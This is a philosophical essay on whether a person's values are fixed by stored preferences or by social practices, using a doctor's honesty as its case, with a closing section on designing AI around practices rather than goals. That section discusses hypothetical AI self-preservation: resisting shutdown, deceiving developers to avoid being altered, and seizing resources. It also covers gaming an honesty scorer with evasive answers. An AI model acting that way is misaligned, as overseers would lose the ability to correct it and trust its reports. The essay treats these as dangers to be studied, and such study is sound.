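Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. By this measure, the second description is hardly more complicated than the first, since it only adds two minus signs, though most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They also argue that a sensible account of a real person, with all her biases, is probably more complicated than a description like the third, which just lists what she does. This argument is less convincing, because although they show that a sensible account would be very long, it might still be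 the shortest way to produce something as intricate as human behaviour. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on this argument.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing reasonably. They think people must already share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

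Looking inside an agent doesn't always show what it values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong imagines an agent that can press either of two buttons. Its whole program is to press the first until someone else presses a control button, then press the second until the control button is pressed again, and so on. The agent might value pressing the first button, with the control button sometimes overriding it. It might value pressing the second and only sometimes be free to do so. Or each press of the control button might change what it values. But this is a poor example against the stored-function view. The program contains no ranking, so a defender of that view can say that the agent has no values and that all three descriptions are wrong.

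### What inner structure can add

If the doctor does have a stored ranking, scientists could in principle find out how it works. Imagine two doctors who always tell the truth. Each has one group of cells that responds to the option of telling the truth and another that responds to the option of lying. The first doctor chooses the option whose group is more active, which is normally the truth group. The second chooses the option whose group is less active, which for her is normally the truth group. If an experimenter stimulated the lie group in each doctor until it was by far the more active, the first would start to lie and the second would still tell the truth. A third doctor, who is honest out of habit, might have no such cells.

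Inner structure can show whether an agent has something like a ranking and how that ranking leads to action. A defender of stored values can appeal to this evidence, while someone who thinks that only practice settles values can't. But this evidence doesn't quite answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Most people would say that activity in the second doctor's cells reflects how bad each option seems to her. Someone could still insist that it reflects how much she wants each option, and that she always does what she wants least. Ruling this out requires assuming that people are generally drawn towards what they want. That is very reasonable, but it connects wanting with conduct, and a practice-based theorist can assume it too.

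Inner structure is more useful for choosing among the 64 rules. Two doctors with identical records might differ in whether anything in them responds to the fact that a patient has a decision to make. They would then treat the businessman differently, and this inner difference exists before either meets him. The rule about 2030 is even easier to exclude. If the doctor's mechanism for honesty doesn't depend on the date, she would begin deceiving everyone in 2030 only if she had changed or something in her had broken. A practice-based theorist could use these facts only by counting what the doctor would do as part of the doctor's practice, which is one of the replies open to the theorist.

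This is an advantage for stored values, but it depends on the doctor having a stored ranking, and the evidence for such rankings is much better in monkeys choosing juice than in people deciding whether to be honest. The difficulties with the stored-function view also don't show that the practice-based view is right, since both may be wrong if neither can explain what makes values determinate. But a critic can't recommend stored functions for making values determinate without also explaining what a stored item stands for and when it is malfunctioning.

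In the biopsy case, if the doctor had a stored ranking that morning, it led her to a plan she later thought dishonest. Perhaps the ranking was her value at the time and she later acquired a different one. Or perhaps she had valued the patient's understanding all along and the ranking was a poor guide to it. A scientist who knew every connection in her brain could have predicted both the plan and her change of mind without knowing which of these was true.

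## What could make practice-based values determinate

The doctor's practice so far fits 64 rules about when to tell a patient his diagnosis. They differ only over patients who have asked not to know and also have a decision to make, a family that wants her to keep quiet, or both. Her practice also fits a rule under which she starts deceiving everyone in 2030. If her values consist in her practice, something about that practice must exclude the 2030 rule and most of the 64. A few of the 64 can remain, since honest doctors may reasonably disagree about the businessman who doesn't want to know his diagnosis and is about to invest his savings.

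### What the doctor would do

A practice may include what people are disposed to do as well as what they have already done. *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo) gives the example of a sugar cube wrapped in plastic in a glass of water. The cube is soluble although it isn't dissolving. Similarly, even before the doctor meets the businessman, she may be disposed to tell him his diagnosis.

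If she would tell him both when his illness was fatal and when it wasn't, her disposition settles two of the six open kinds of case and leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules. If she has a firm disposition in all six, only one rule is left. Her dispositions also rule out the 2030 rule, as long as they don't depend on the date.

Kripke's objection about mistakes applies here too. If the doctor's dispositions settle what she values, then the comforting lies she tells when exhausted don't fall short of her values.

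A defender could count only the doctor's dispositions under good conditions, when she is rested, well informed and not afraid of a lawsuit. But the defender then has to say which conditions are good. Some people are franker when they are tired than when they are rested. We treat the doctor's tiredness as a distortion because we already assume that she values honesty.

An account of a person's values works better if it includes how she is disposed to correct herself. A man who forgets to carry says that 19 + 19 is 28, but if he counted two piles of 19 coins, he would get 38 and withdraw his first answer. A doctor who lies to a patient in the evening telephones the next morning to correct the lie. Heras-Escribano and colleagues describe a heavy smoker, Manolo, who is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. After his doctor warns him about lung disease, he still feels the pull but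 resists it. They conclude that a norm stops him, and that norms differ in kind from dispositions. This doesn't follow, because his resistance could be a second disposition that opposes the first.

But people's corrections of themselves can also be mistaken. The building inspector came to regard his early scruples as naive, and a persuasive manager might convince the doctor that candour is cruel. Even if we count only the corrections that would survive further reflection, the doctor's dispositions might still fit more than one rule, because her conclusions could depend on whom she talked to first.

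Pelland recommends Ruth Millikan's answer, which relies on history instead of ideal conditions. Millikan's 1990 example is the male hoverfly, which follows a rule for intercepting passing females: it turns through an angle that depends on how fast the female's image crosses its eye. A sceptic can invent a rule that matches this one at every speed any hoverfly has met but differs at some speed in between. Millikan replied that only the original rule explains why the flies' ancestors caught females, because the invented exception never contributed to their success.

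The doctor's teachers similarly encouraged ways of talking that had worked with patients. Some worked because people who know the truth can make plans, and others because people trust a doctor who respects their wishes. None worked because of the date, so this history rules out the 2030 rule. But the two explanations imply different answers about the businessman, so the history doesn't settle his case.

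### What her colleagues agree on

Kripke thought that nothing about a person considered on her own makes it true that she means addition by "plus". On Wittgenstein's behalf, he proposed that people say she means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and correct her when her answers differ. According to de Pinedo García (2020), in *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*, readers usually take Wittgenstein to mean that acting correctly is acting as others do. In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil asked for 1000 + 2 answers "1004", and explains that he took the instruction to mean adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. On the usual reading, he is wrong because nobody else continues this way.

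Suppose all the doctor's colleagues would tell a patient who has a decision to make, as long as his family hasn't asked for silence. Their agreement excludes 48 of the 64 rules. If they are divided, their views exclude none.

Whole communities can be wrong, however. Most of the doctors in Oken's survey preferred to hide a diagnosis of cancer. If agreement settles what honesty requires, then a young doctor among them who thought this dishonest was mistaken. She would have become right when her colleagues changed their minds, even though her own view had stayed the same. Kripke avoids this result because he only describes when people say that someone has followed a rule, and doesn't claim that their agreement makes an answer right. But then their agreement doesn't make the doctor's values determinate either.

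Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, accept that agreement isn't enough and that a person can follow rules alone. Someone can invent a game of patience, play it correctly a few times and forget it. A woman who spills milk whenever she pours from a carton can try holding it the other way round, and nobody has to tell her that this is better. They think other people matter because they first teach her that what seems right to her may not be right, and after that she can correct herself.

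This is a good account of how people learn to doubt themselves. But if a community teaches them only that, it can't tell the doctor what to do about the businessman.

The sociologist and philosopher Stephen Turner raised another doubt in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994). Social theorists often explain a group's behavior by a shared practice, something tacit that its members all have and pass on to newcomers. Turner writes in *Practice Then and Now* that the book questioned whether people who take part in the same activity have the same tacit possessions. Newcomers can observe only what others do and say, so each has to form her own habits from her own experience.

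Two junior doctors might train under the same consultant and watch her keep quiet when patients ask her to. One gets into the habit of following patients' wishes, and the other of following them unless the patient has a decision to make. The consultant can't see the difference because they behave alike in every case that comes up. Turner thinks that nothing guarantees she has passed on the same thing to both, and that similar habits are enough to explain why they act alike. *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner) likewise presents him as starting from habit and tacit knowledge rather than from practices as entities that exist in their own right.

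Turner's argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a hidden rule, shared by all competent doctors, already covers the businessman. It is less of a problem if the practice includes what people do openly when their habits diverge. Faced with the businessman, one junior doctor speaks and the other keeps quiet. They discover that they disagree and argue about who is right. A theory can start from this kind of dispute without assuming that the two doctors have anything identical inside them.

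### Treating an action as right or wrong

The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of this kind in *Making It Explicit* (1994). According to *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, he wanted concepts drawn from social practice to take the central role that philosophers of language usually give to representation. He thought people can treat an action as correct or incorrect before anyone states a rule about it, and he reached this view by rejecting two alternatives.

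Not every standard can depend on an explicit rule, because people must sometimes be able to apply a rule correctly without another rule that tells them how. Suppose the hospital has a written rule that doctors must respect a patient's wish not to know. The businessman made his request before he thought of investing his savings, so the doctor has to judge whether it still counts, and she can judge this well or badly. The hospital could write a second rule about which requests count, but she could misapply that one too, and a third rule would have the same problem.

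Alternatively, the correct action could be the one that continues a regular pattern. Brandom objects that any finite series of actions fits many patterns, and people can choose whichever they like. Whatever the doctor does next will fit some pattern that also covers everything she has done before, so if any pattern would do, she could never make a mistake. Anyone who says she ought to continue a particular pattern has already decided what counts as a mistake.

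The doctor's record shows why the simplest pattern isn't always the right one. So far, only a patient's request not to know has changed what she does. His family's wishes and pending decisions have never made a difference, so someone who continued the simplest pattern would ignore both. But the doctor and her colleagues treat the two differently. She often tells junior doctors that patients need the truth to plan their lives, whereas nobody on the ward treats a family's wishes as a reason to tell a patient more or less.

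In Brandom's theory, people create standards by treating one another's actions as correct or incorrect. He imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. The others might beat anyone who goes in without a leaf, or they might forbid him to attend the weekly festival. If he goes anyway, they treat that as wrong too. So a punishment can itself be a change in what someone may do.

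People who can talk also keep track of what others have committed themselves to. A nurse who has heard the doctor say that patients need the truth to plan their lives can hold her to it in the businessman's case, even if the doctor hasn't noticed that it applies. Giromini and Mondaca (2024), who defend this approach as an account of skilled action, emphasise that such exchanges have a distinctive generality. The nurse's correction concerns this patient, but it also bears on others like him.

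This generality lets one reason exclude many rules at once. If a family's request makes no difference, the doctor keeps quiet with every patient who has asked not to know and has no decision to make, because she already does so when the family has said nothing. She still has to decide whether to tell those who do have a decision to make, once for fatal illnesses and once for the rest. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 rules. The number falls further if she and her colleagues treat other features as irrelevant:

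| What makes no difference | Rules left |
|---|---|
| The family's request | 4 |
| The family's request and whether the illness is fatal | 2 |
| Both of these and whether the patient has a decision to make | 1 |

The two rules in the middle row are to always respect the patient's wish, and to respect it unless he has a decision to make. Most people would have considered these two from the start. Nobody treats the date as a reason for lying either, which excludes the 2030 rule.

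*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) objects that the original problem also applies to disapproval. Suppose the nurse frowns when the doctor says nothing to the businessman. She may be treating silence as wrong with anyone who has a decision to make, with anyone who is about to invest money, or with anyone before 2030. Her frowns, like the doctor's actions, are finite in number, so they fit many standards if Brandom describes them only as behaviour. He could instead describe them as disapproval of one thing in particular, but then he would be assuming the content he set out to explain.

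Brandom can reply that he never meant to describe responses such as frowns only as behaviour. A frown can be a mistake, and other people can correct it. In 1979 he had already imagined a community where people's responses decide whether someone has kept to a practice, and each response must itself accord with another practice. He saw no reason why this chain must end in a pattern that an outsider could describe without words like "correct".

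A similar idea helps explain how a whole community can be wrong. Jürgen Habermas doubted that Brandom could get objective standards out of social ones, and Brandom, in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, calls the doubt understandable. In Brandom's theory, each person distinguishes what others think they have committed themselves to from what they really have. Nobody, including the majority, has the final word on what those real commitments are. The young doctor in Chicago could therefore say that her colleagues' own commitments required them to tell patients the truth, even if none of them agreed.

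Brandom rejects the sceptic's demand for a fact that anyone could state without assuming any standards. He has a good reason to, because the demand seems as hard to meet for "plus" as for honesty. But rejecting it means that a practice-based theorist can't build values out of movements that a camera could record, because she has to describe people as getting things right or wrong from the beginning.

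Brandom's account also explains more about the standards that apply to the doctor than about what she cares about. A cynical colleague who repeats her remark about planning takes on the same commitments, though he may not care whether patients can plan. To have the value, the doctor must also hold herself to the standard, and her unease when she falls short is part of how she does so.

### What is at stake between people

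The philosopher Joseph Rouse argues that actions belong to the same practice because people respond to one another's actions by correcting them, copying them, building on them or punishing them. In doing so, they hold one another accountable for something that is at stake in what they do. They needn't agree on what that is, and they may come to understand it differently as they go on. Rouse agrees with Brandom that a practice isn't a regular pattern of behaviour, and he also denies that it is a hidden rule inside the participants.

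In the biopsy case, the doctor at first thought the main thing at stake was whether her patient would give up. After the nurse's careful answer misled the patient, it also mattered whether he was planning his last months around a mistake. On this account, the doctor, the nurse and the patient were taking part in one practice because each had to answer for what they did to the others, not because they had the same idea of honesty.

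Rouse's account doesn't require identical habits, so it avoids Turner's 1994 objection. Turner (2007), in *Explaining Normativity*, argues that Rouse avoids it only by saying something uninformative, and wonders whether there is anything left to explain. One could also argue that habits and expectations already explain why the nurse and the doctor act as they do, and that adding that they are accountable to each other doesn't identify a further cause.

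Turner is right that accountability isn't a further cause, but it does distinguish cases that look alike if one considers only habits. Commuters who open their umbrellas when it starts to rain have similar habits, but a man who leaves his closed doesn't owe the others an explanation, whereas a nurse who misleads a patient does owe one. An observer who ignored this difference might still predict very well what people on the ward would do next, but he wouldn't understand what they were arguing about.

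Unequal power is a more serious difficulty. Rouse (2006) cites Sherry Ortner's observation that anthropologists influenced by Marxism who studied practices often saw culture as constraint or domination. On some wards, consultants correct nurses but nobody dares to correct the consultants. The consultants' view of what is at stake may then prevail because nobody can challenge it, and a whole practice can stay bad for a long time in the same way. Rouse can reply that silencing the nurses doesn't change what is at stake for the patients. That is surely true, but then what is at stake can't depend only on what people actually hold one another to.

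His account may exclude fewer of the 64 rules than Brandom's, because it lets people with something at stake claim a say. A patient's daughter could argue that she will have to look after him, so the family's wishes should count after all. Suppose those wishes can count only in favour of silence. The doctor then keeps quiet whenever the patient has asked not to know and has no decision to make. If he does have a decision to make, she could always keep quiet, always tell him, or tell him unless his family objects. With three options for fatal illnesses and three for other illnesses, 3 × 3 = 9 rules remain.

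The other 55 include the rule that treats a family's request for silence as her reason to speak. Nobody on the ward could say what would be at stake in following that rule, or in starting to lie in 2030. To choose among the remaining nine, the daughter, the doctor and the patient would have to argue about whose interests matter most, and Rouse wouldn't expect them to have settled this in advance.

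### Whether keeping going sets a standard

Rouse draws on many of the same ideas as the enactivists, as *Who's to Blame for Injustice?* points out. But enactivists think standards exist even where there is nobody to be accountable to. They hold that a bacterium has a norm of keeping itself going because it produces and maintains itself. The corresponding norm for the doctor's body excludes none of the 64 rules, because her survival doesn't depend on which she follows.

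Heras-Escribano and colleagues deny that a bacterium has a norm. They argue that a norm requires a community, the possibility of error, and a way for the agent to tell following the norm from merely thinking it is, which they think agents learn when others correct them. A bacterium just acts on its dispositions. If it dies, its behaviour wasn't enough to keep it alive in that environment. They write that "the only wrong cell is the dead one" because they see no basis for calling that behaviour incorrect or for separating the cell's failure from bad luck.

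Enactivists can answer with adaptivity, an organism's capacity to detect that it is getting closer to death and counteract this. Two bacteria with low reserves might be in the same sugar gradient. One swims towards the sugar, while the other has a damaged receptor and swims away from it. Both are alive, but the second is already doing worse by the standard of keeping itself going. The environment is the same for both, so the failure isn't just bad luck.

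In the 2015 version of the objection, critics argue that adaptivity doesn't solve the problem. They return to the pupil who says that 1000 + 2 is 1004. If any way of responding to the plus sign were correct as long as it kept him alive, his answer could be correct, since he may be in excellent health, but it is wrong. An organism that treats something as good for itself may likewise have no way to tell what is correct from what merely seems correct to it.

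De Pinedo García has since withdrawn the objection, calling it "misplaced". He now thinks a frog that fails to catch a fly has failed by a standard of its own, even if nobody is there to see it. Something counts as following a rule as long as another agent in a similar position could act in a similar way, so the frog doesn't need a community to correct it. But he still rejects the enactivists' idea that such standards are natural facts for biologists to describe. In his view, seeing the frog as an agent already involves taking an evaluative attitude towards it, which differs from reporting one of its properties.

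The example of the two bacteria makes it reasonable to say that self-maintenance sets some standard, whether or not we call it a norm. The example of the pupil shows that this standard doesn't settle what people mean or value. Human valuing also includes thinking that one's feelings are merited, and it is hard to see how anyone could think that without distinguishing what seems right from what is right. So the objection doesn't refute the biological claim, but it does show that the doctor's honesty can't be derived from her metabolism.

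Some enactivists try to fill this gap by connecting individual norms with social ones. In *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, Mojica separates an agent's point of view from the standard for judging the agent's actions. The standard comes from the self-maintaining system that an interaction belongs to, which may be larger than the agent. On this view, the pupil can be healthy and still wrong, because his answer belongs to a shared activity of counting and calculating that would break down if everyone used "plus" in their own way.

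It remains to explain how a shared standard comes to matter to the individual. In *Recognition and the grounding of normativity*, Mojica takes from Brandom the idea that people become participants in a practice by recognising one another as participants. She combines it with participatory sense-making, so that through recognition people both change one another and maintain their identities. *From autonomy to heteronomy (and back)* likewise describes a view on which social structures make social life possible as well as constraining it. The doctor is a trusted doctor only while patients treat her as one. If she loses their trust, she loses part of who she is, so their standards aren't merely external to her.

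But even if her relationships with patients are self-maintaining processes, Barrett's objection applies to them. The enactive norm rules out only what would threaten a process, and many different rules could keep these relationships going. Suppose her patients' trust would survive anything except her telling a man what he had asked not to hear when he had no decision to make. That settles two of the six open kinds of case and leaves 16 rules. Some of these are silly, such as a rule that when a man has a decision to make, she tells him only if his family wants her to keep quiet. The norm might not even exclude the 2030 rule, because a skilful enough liar could keep her patients' trust. An enactivist who wants to call that trust less valuable needs a standard other than the survival of the relationship.

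*Levels and Norm-Development* credits enactivists with seeing social norms as open-ended, because they keep developing through tensions between people who are each trying to maintain their own way of life. So enactivists needn't expect present relationships to settle every case.

### Leaving some questions open

The last possibility is that the doctor's values are partly indeterminate until she and others settle what they require. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly bans cars, but people can fully understand it and still not know whether it bans roller skates. The people who made it may never have thought about skates. Someone has to decide, and that decision can be better or worse even if the rule doesn't determine it.

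This answer doesn't exclude any of the 64 rules. It relies on the other answers to exclude the 2030 rule and the silly ones, and accepts what remains. If only the two most sensible rules are left, nothing yet settles whether the doctor's honesty requires her to tell the businessman. Her decision will settle more if she gives a reason. Telling him without explanation would leave 32 of the 64 rules. If she tells him because patients who have a decision to make need to know, her reason covers all four open kinds of case that involve a decision and leaves only 2² = 4 rules. If her colleagues already ignore families' requests, only one rule is left.

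It also helps with the question of whether she revised her honesty after the biopsy or acquired a new value. A value can give someone a reason for a change without requiring it. Her patient's mistaken belief gave her such a reason, so she could revise her value even if nothing about her had already settled exactly how much she ought to say.

People who want advice may find this disappointing. If the doctor asks the hospital's ethics adviser what her honesty requires, the adviser can't look up an answer that doesn't exist yet, but can still tell her which options her past reasons exclude and what each remaining option would commit her to with later patients. De Pinedo García argues that nobody has the last word about values in the way an expert may have it about facts, which suits this kind of advice. But someone who asks what he really cares about, perhaps when deciding whether to leave his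 wife, often hopes there is something to discover. If his values are still undetermined on that question, the adviser has to tell him that part of the answer depends on what he does next.

Blame is harder to account for. Suppose the doctor says nothing, and the businessman invests his savings and dies six months later, leaving his family in debt. She then decides that an honest doctor would have told him. If her honesty hadn't settled the matter beforehand, she didn't betray it by keeping quiet, just as nobody breaks a law a court hasn't yet created. Her colleagues can still blame her for not asking him whether his request covered a decision like this one, since both of the remaining rules allowed her to ask. But she may feel that she failed him in a deeper way, and this view implies that she is judging her silence by a standard she adopted later.

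The view excuses people only where the reasons they have already accepted leave open what a value requires, though it may seem to excuse everyone. Other people can check whether those reasons settle the question. The corrupt inspector would be wrong to say that nothing had settled whether honest inspection requires visiting the building. His excuse for the first bottle of wine was that his certificate would be true, which already committed him to visiting, because nobody can honestly certify a building he hasn't seen.

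How much indeterminacy hinders prediction depends on what the prediction is based on. A doctor whose values leave the businessman's case open has no settled preference between telling him and keeping quiet, so her preferences are incomplete and no single utility function represents her values. A decision theorist could use a separate function for each rule her values leave open and make a prediction only when all the functions agree, but in the businessman's case they disagree. Someone might still predict that she will tell him from her habits, her mood or the number of patients waiting outside. That prediction could be very reliable without showing that her honesty required her to tell him.

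## Artificial agents guided by practices instead of goals

Writers who apply MacIntyre's ideas or enactivism to machines think designers should not start by giving an AI system a goal, though they disagree about what to do instead. Suppose a hospital wants a system to tell patients their diagnoses. A doctor learns what honesty requires over many years, from nurses who correct her and patients who misunderstand her, but the system's designers have to give it some guidance before it meets anyone. Many researchers would choose a goal, such as patients understanding their illness, and make the system as good as possible at achieving it.

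### Intelligence in the service of any goal

Starting with a goal makes sense if an agent's goals are separate from its intelligence. The best-known version of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 2012 paper in which Bostrom treats intelligence as roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning and says that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve "any goal". On this definition, a system could be an excellent planner even if its only final goal were to make more paperclips.

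The thesis is about what is possible rather than likely, but it makes the choice of goal look very important. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee. If it is clever enough, it will try to stop people switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal would give the machine the same reason to resist, even if nobody built in a wish to survive.

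### Doing mathematics mathematically

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AIs shouldn't have them either. He thinks people act rationally by fitting their actions to practices. He takes the word from MacIntyre, but his definition puts more weight on how a practice keeps itself going. A practice in his sense is a network of four things:

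- actions
- dispositions to act
- criteria for evaluating actions
- resources for acting

Actions that score well by the criteria must also tend to bring about more actions that score well. In mathematics, the actions include proving theorems, the dispositions include a habit of checking special cases, the criteria include elegance and clarity, and the resources include the theorems earlier mathematicians proved. A good proof often gives other people a method they can use, so it leads to more good proofs.

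Grietzer relies on an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote that the best mathematics belongs to a larger story and leads to further good work of many kinds. Grietzer finds it artificial to read this as a goal, producing as much good mathematics as possible, together with a theory about how to reach it. He argues that the best mathematics a person can do is ordinarily also roughly the mathematics that will help the subject most, so she doesn't have to choose between doing mathematics well and promoting it. He admits there are exceptions. If a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematical research on condition that the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the long division would help mathematics enormously without being excellent mathematics.

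His formula for this way of acting is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics mathematically, and friends deepen a friendship by being good friends. The formula rules out many effective methods. A scientist who only wanted people to believe the truth might spread it by fraud, bribery and threats. Scientists who promote science scientifically submit their work to colleagues, who may show that it is wrong. Their criticism filters each scientist's influence, so no one person's theory of where science should go determines its direction. This is the most convincing part of the essay because it gives a reason for restricting the means. A scientist who fakes his data damages the best method he has for finding out whether he is right.

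An agent like this doesn't fit Bostrom's picture well. A planner could swap mathematics for paperclips and go on planning as before, but a mathematician's standards of good reasoning come partly from mathematics. Still, Grietzer allows that agents with fixed goals may be a natural kind of agent too. He therefore doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which says only that such agents are possible. He offers designers an alternative that he thinks is safer.

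Grietzer is cautious about how safe such an AI would be. An AI that promoted mathematics mathematically would try to influence the subject only through excellent work, but somebody has to decide what counts as part of doing the work. A human mathematician picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI might search the web for papers, or it might seize the whole planet to get more computing power. Grietzer thinks that mathematics probably has natural boundaries that exclude seizing the planet, and that they will be more stable if a separate "support practice" handles things like equipment. Couples therapy, for example, supports a marriage but has its own standards. Even so, an AI therapist devoted to a couple on Mars might strip the Earth of resources to serve them better. Grietzer answers that agents must carry on every practice kindly, honestly and carefully,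 so much of the safety has to come from these virtues.

### Transparency as a practice

Grietzer treats kindness, honesty and transparency as practices that apply to everything an agent does. Developers want AI systems to be transparent, and he thinks the two obvious ways to ask for this fail. An AI with the goal of being as transparent as possible over its lifetime might deceive its developers, or even attack them, to stop them from making it less transparent later. An AI with a rule against lying might find ways around the rule. An AI that promoted transparency transparently would try to be open now and to become more open, without scheming to achieve this.

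He sketches how such an agent would choose. Its score for an action is the sum of two amounts:

score = value of the action's own honesty + value of the honesty expected from later actions

Both amounts have an upper limit, and the limit on the second is lower. Suppose that the action's own honesty can count for up to 10 points and later honesty for up to 3. The hospital's system might then face these options:

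| Option | Honesty now | Honesty later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a patient frankly | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Put off part of the answer until it can explain it clearly | 8.5 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Deceive its developers to keep them from altering it | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent accepts a small loss of frankness now for a large improvement later, but it won't deceive anyone for the sake of future honesty. If later honesty could count for any number of points, a long enough honest future would make the deception worthwhile. Capping it at 3 points prevents this, because no future can then make up for losing more than 3 points now.

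Grietzer also expects such agents to be more stable. He imagines a democratic government that sets up secret police to find plotters against democracy and increases their funding whenever they report one. The police have an incentive to keep finding plotters, and they may distort the government they were meant to protect. A government that promotes democracy democratically has no department that works by different standards from the rest. Similarly, if every part of an AI is rewarded for honesty, no part should drift towards some other aim. This is plausible, but Grietzer reports no experiments on training such an agent.

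### Optimising optimally, and goals with constraints

If an AI's only practice is optimising, the formula amounts to "promote optimisation optimally", which gives no guidance. Grietzer replies that a practice must have several more specific standards that tend to be met together, as elegance in proofs and strength in theorems often are. Optimising has no such standards of its own, since nobody can judge whether a step is optimal without knowing what the agent is trying to optimise. So optimising isn't a practice, and the formula doesn't apply to it.

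Gaining power is a harder case. Powerful acts bring money, allies and information, which tend to increase together and make further powerful acts possible. "Promote power powerfully" isn't empty, and it fits Grietzer's definition at least as well as kindness does. He acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" spread themselves too. Designers therefore can't use the formula to decide which practices to choose, just as readers of MacIntyre couldn't use his definition to show what was wrong with duelling. A weaker version of the orthogonality thesis also survives, because great intelligence could apparently be combined with any practice that sustains itself, including a terrible one.

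One can also describe the honest agent as having the goal of future honesty and a heavy penalty for dishonesty now. Grietzer concedes this. The sum in his sketch is already a utility function, and he accepts that any pattern of behaviour can be rewritten as one. He says the difference is in what the function responds to. If two complete histories of the world are identical except that the agent tells a particular lie in one of them, an agent whose goal is an honest world will value them almost equally, because one lie barely changes the total. Grietzer's agent will rank the history with the lie well below the other.

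That difference is real and shows in the two agents' behavior, but it doesn't support the claim that rational agents have no goals. A designer might also reasonably ask what is wrong with an ordinary goal and a strict rule against lying. The best answer is that an agent with such a rule still gains whenever it finds a deception the rule doesn't cover, such as a statement that is literally true but misleading, while an agent that scores its actions by their honesty gains nothing from such a statement.

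But this holds only if the score measures honesty. Developers would probably have to train another model to give the scores, and if that model scored some evasive answers as honest, the agent would learn to be evasive. The simulated robot whose signal rewarded it for avoiding the light failed in much the same way. Grietzer proposes that developers use each trained agent to build a better scoring model, with human experts judging whether each new model measures honesty better than the last.

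In Grietzer's theory, the standards of a practice are partly defined by how they develop as people do their best to meet them. Whether the hospital system's honesty requires it to warn the businessman could therefore depend on what honest agents later come to accept. During training, however, human experts decide what counts as honesty. If AIs eventually did most of the mathematics and judged most of it too, they would develop its standards, and people might no longer understand or share them.

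### Whether a designed system can have values of its own

Grietzer assumes that a trained AI could care about honesty, but enactivists doubt that a designed system could care about anything. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that if a designer has fully specified a system's identity, and the system can't regenerate itself, it can only follow the laws in its design, "no matter how plastic, adaptive, or life-like its performance". It may learn from experience, but it will eventually reach a limit that somebody else set. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that people also have limits they didn't choose, but say that an organism differs from such a system because its own activity produces some of its limits.

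Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, discuss a robot with two extra inputs meant to represent hunger and thirst. The inputs change what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think that saying the robot wants a drink is only a metaphor, like saying a thermostat is concerned about the temperature. They also consider a robot that moves around on a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must stay on one side of the table. If it then crossed the middle, it would fail by the experimenter's standard, but nothing would have gone wrong for the robot.

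Froese and Ziemke set two conditions for an artificial agent to have goals of its own. It must generate its own identity, and it must regulate its interactions with its environment to stay within the limits of its viability. Today's robots don't meet the first condition, because a robot that is switched off is still the same robot, whereas an organism that stops its activity is dead. Froese and Ziemke regard both conditions as necessary but don't claim they are sufficient.

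They call the first condition the "hard problem of enactive AI". To meet it, they argue, engineers would have to design surroundings in which an agent could form itself. They rule out designing the agent directly and using simulated evolution, which needs individuals to select from before it can begin.

This demand is hard to reconcile with the rest of the enactive account. If a bacterium that lightning created by chance would have values, an identical one that an engineer assembled molecule by molecule should have them too. Froese and Ziemke may be right that nobody could build such a thing directly, but that engineering limit wouldn't show that the assembled bacterium would lack values. *Living systems* raises the more basic objection that the dynamics between organisms and their surroundings don't justify enactivists in talking about purposes at all. If so, meeting the two conditions wouldn't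 give a machine purposes either.

The first condition is also vague, because Froese and Ziemke require only that a system generate its identity "at some level of description". Suppose a program earns money online, rents the servers it runs on, repairs its own code and stops for good if the money runs out. It doesn't make its own hardware, but described as a set of transactions and computations, it keeps itself going. Whether it counts as an agent with its own goals seems to depend on the description one chooses.

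According to these enactivists, a genuine artificial agent's values are determined by what it must do to continue as the system it is. The hospital's system has no such needs, so it values nothing, and its apparent concern for patients belongs to its designers. Even if it did maintain itself, its need to survive would determine very little about honesty, just as the doctor's metabolism excluded none of the 64 rules. It would also have its own reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Froese and Ziemke wanted artificial agents mainly as models to help scientists understand living minds, so they were not concerned with this danger.

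### Making machines more like people

Cannon applies enactivism to AI safety. He recalls King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Researchers usually respond to such cases by trying to specify the objective better. Cannon thinks they do this because they define intelligence as the ability to solve problems, and leave out the ability to tell what the problem is. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, similarly object to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They argue that goals often take shape gradually, while agents are already interacting, and that this process takes intelligence too.

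Russell had already seen the danger of fixed objectives. He proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would ask permission and let people switch it off. Cannon replies that Russell is still specifying an objective, only at a higher level. He accepts that the machine would be cautious, but points out that nothing guarantees it will come to understand people better. That isn't much of a criticism, since a cautious machine that doesn't understand people is far better than a confident one that doesn't. The criticism would be stronger if he added that the machine can't learn people's preferences from their behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many different preferences.

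His own proposal rests on a short argument:

1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So beings of similar kinds will have similar values.

He concludes that engineers should make AI as much like human beings as possible. It should have a body, live among people, use tools that extend its abilities, and be precarious in the way organisms are.

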